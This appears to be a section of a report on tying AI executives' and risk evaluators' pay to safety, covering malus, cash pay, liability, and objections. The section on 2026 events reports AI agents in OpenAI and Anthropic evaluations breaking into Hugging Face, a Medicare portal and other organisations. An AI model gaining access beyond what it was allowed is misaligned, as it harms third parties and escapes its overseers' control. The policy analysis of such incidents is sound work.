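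These proposals affect executives only indirectly, through the value of their shares, but they could have a larger effect than a bonus. If an unsafe release raised a company's yearly insurance bill by $500 million, shareholders would bear that cost immediately, whether or not an accident followed.

### A catastrophe that nobody survives

Malus works only if a committee can meet to apply it, a court can uphold the decision if necessary, and the executive still values the money. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone or destroyed the institutions that enforce contracts, cancelling the executive's shares would not penalize them any further.

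In the earlier worked example, the executive has $36 million of unvested shares under malus. Suppose a hasty launch carries a 2% chance of a serious accident that people survive and a 1% chance of a catastrophe that nobody survives. Malus makes the launch cost the executive $720,000 on average, all from the 2% chance. If the chance of catastrophe rose from 1% to 10%, that expected cost would stay the same.

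Deferring pay for longer can't solve this and may weaken the penalty. An executive who sees a 5% chance each year of an event that makes money worthless will value shares due in seven years at only about 70% of their price. Executives also have their own lives to protect, but that reason for caution doesn't depend on how the company pays them.

Liability and insurance have the same limit. An insurer would never have to pay a claim after a disaster that kills everyone, so it has no financial reason to charge for that risk, although it would charge for the risk of smaller disasters that the same precautions might prevent. Financial penalties meant to deter a disaster that kills everyone therefore have to apply beforehand, to conduct that makes it more likely, such as skipping a test or ignoring an auditor's warning.

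### Cash for the people who assess risk

*Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity*, a short forum post from 2024, recommends paying cash instead of shares to the employees who judge whether a new AI model is safe to build and release. AI companies pay nearly all their staff partly in shares, including these evaluators. The shares would probably fall if the company stopped releasing models, so an evaluator who raises the alarm could lose a lot of money. The proposal would remove this bad incentive instead of adding a good one, applying the weaker-incentive remedy from Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to a small group.

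OpenAI's pay shows how much money can be involved. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee* reports that the company advertised for a Head of Preparedness, who deals with AI risks, at $555,000 a year plus shares. If the holder received only the average employee's $1.5 million in shares, shares would make up 73% of the total pay.

One commenter on the post objected that a warning may be more convincing when it costs the person giving it a lot of money. Paying evaluators like everyone else might also make them seem more like colleagues, so other staff might accept their judgement more readily. The commenter still concluded that companies should pay evaluators in cash. Another replied that if a warning's effect depends on how loyal its author seems, the company's risk management is already broken.

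Cost was another concern. One participant estimated that mid-level engineers and researchers earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in shares, so replacing the shares of 1,000 people with cash would cost about $600 million. But evaluators are a small part of the staff, and doing this for 50 of them would cost about $30 million. A company can raise the cash by selling shares to investors.

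Deciding who counts as an evaluator is harder. One reply named company leaders and safety staff among the obvious people with influence over risk assessments. Researchers also move between teams, and someone who joins the evaluation team may still own shares from an earlier job. A strict rule would require them to sell those shares, which could discourage good people from joining the team.

Commenters also proposed replacements for ordinary shares:

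- "Windfall equity" would pay out only if AI turned out to be safe and hugely beneficial. Someone would have to define and judge that outcome, perhaps decades later.
- A large prize would go to evaluators whose warnings proved correct, with no pay until then. As another commenter objected, this would exclude people without other income and leave them open to influence from anyone who offered to support them.
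- Personal liability would make those who control or finance AI development pay for failures, as some bankers did before the 1930s. Under that older US rule, shareholders of a failed bank could lose an amount equal to the face value of their shares on top of their investment.

Even a modern version of the banking rule, based on market value, would cover only part of the damage from a very large disaster. In the earlier example of a $1.5 trillion developer that causes $10 trillion of damage, shareholders would be liable for at most another $1.5 trillion.

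Paying evaluators in cash doesn't help if executives with billions in shares can overrule them. A company could also give the final decision on release to people who own no shares. The board committees promised in the White House accord might take this role, but the accord's published clauses require only that they be "independent". At Anthropic, the trustees own no shares, but the directors can own them.

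### How three measures would have scored the events of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI learned in August, and reported in September, that its agents had also gained access to a portal for Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people.

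On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured evaluations dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. By the end of September, Anthropic had reported four cases of unauthorised access, and OpenAI and Meta had reported others, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

The table applies three possible measures to these events, assuming each company had offered its chief executive $1 million a year for safety. The first deducts $250,000 for every incident the company discloses. The second pays if outsiders evaluate each model before release. The third pays if the company reports incidents within 15 days of learning about them, the normal limit for critical safety incidents under California's law.

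| Event | Count of disclosed incidents | Outside evaluations before release | Report within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI's chief executive loses $250,000 | No effect | Pays if OpenAI reported by 4 August |
| Medicare portal access | OpenAI's chief executive loses $250,000 | No effect | Pays nothing if OpenAI learned of it before 17 August |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Anthropic's chief executive loses $750,000 | No effect | Depends on when Anthropic found them |

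Based on these events alone, OpenAI's chief executive would receive $500,000 and Anthropic's would receive $250,000. That ranking means little, because the attack on Hugging Face counts as one incident even though about 700 agents joined it, according to AFP, while Anthropic's breaches count as three. If the fourth case had counted, Anthropic's chief executive would have received nothing. A company that never checked its old evaluation logs might have disclosed nothing and paid its chief executive the full $1 million.

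Basing pay on a count of breaches would therefore tempt managers to monitor less, combine several breaches into one report, or persuade a victim to keep quiet. It would also discourage realistic tests of hacking ability, because those tests are the most likely to go wrong.

Under the evaluation measure, executives would have received their full bonus as long as their companies completed the required tests. Yet the intrusion at Hugging Face and Anthropic's three breaches happened during evaluations. A bonus for finishing tests could make such incidents more likely if staff rushed the setup and failed to isolate the models from the internet. Managers might also choose a lenient evaluator or allow it only a few days. A company could instead tie the bonus to passing an unannounced outside check that its test systems are isolated.

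Speed of reporting is the most promising of the three, because managers lose nothing by finding an incident if they report it promptly. But if the clock starts when the company learns of the incident, managers gain by learning of it slowly, or by waiting for a long investigation before anyone formally calls it an incident. Starting the clock when the breach happens gives them a reason to search for breaches. Anthropic would have missed the limit under that rule for any breach in April, since it disclosed them at least 91 days later.

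Staff could also send a two-sentence report within a day and leave out the cause for months. A better plan might pay half for a prompt first notice and half for a full account that the auditor accepts. It could also pay nothing when the victim discovers the incident first, as Hugging Face did. This would reward monitoring, which the simple count discourages.

A gate would have produced a harsher result. The companies promised in the White House accord to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". If executives' bonuses had already depended on that promise, both companies would have failed the condition in July. A gate based on the companies' own frameworks might not have applied, because a framework can require safeguards for releasing a model without covering accidents during tests.

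### The case against, and the replies

Critics can point out that nobody has agreed on how to measure AI safety. Unlike oil companies, which track injury rates, AI developers have no common definition of an incident or a near miss. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set a common testing method either. Until developers agree on one, each board would choose its own measures, probably with advice from the executives it pays.

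The lack of a standard is a good reason to keep the weight of any measure small at first, but it need not be permanent. The oil industry published its common measure of process safety five years after Texas City, and the companies that signed the accord have promised to meet regularly and develop standards. In the meantime, a board could pay executives for simpler things that an auditor can confirm, such as fixing a known fault by an agreed date.

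The founders' wealth is a more serious objection, because no board is likely to offer a safety award large enough to compete with Dario Amodei's billions in shares. Supporters can reply that product heads, security managers and newly hired executives also decide how carefully a company tests its models, and that many of them have much less stock. For founders, changing who makes the release decision would probably do more for safety than changing their pay.

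Payment might also weaken people's sense of duty. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Israel for *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Six of the centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents then came late, and the number stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of a service, so they no longer felt guilty. An executive who loses $250,000 for a breach might similarly consider the matter settled.

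The comparison is limited because the fine was small and the parents had not previously received money for coming late, whereas AI executives already gain financially from releasing models sooner. A large penalty for breaking a rule also seems less like a price than a small deduction for each incident does. Paying evaluators in cash avoids the problem almost entirely, because it puts no price on safety and removes a financial incentive to act against their conscience.

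A company that on its own adopts a strict pay rule may lose executives to competitors without one. In a forum post, Mark suggests an industry body for AI modelled on FINRA, which regulates US stockbrokers under government supervision. The body could require every developer to let experts try to break a model's safeguards before release. Mark doesn't propose a rule on pay, but the same body could require all its members to defer executives' shares or to pay risk evaluators in cash. Executives couldn't escape such a rule by moving to another member company.
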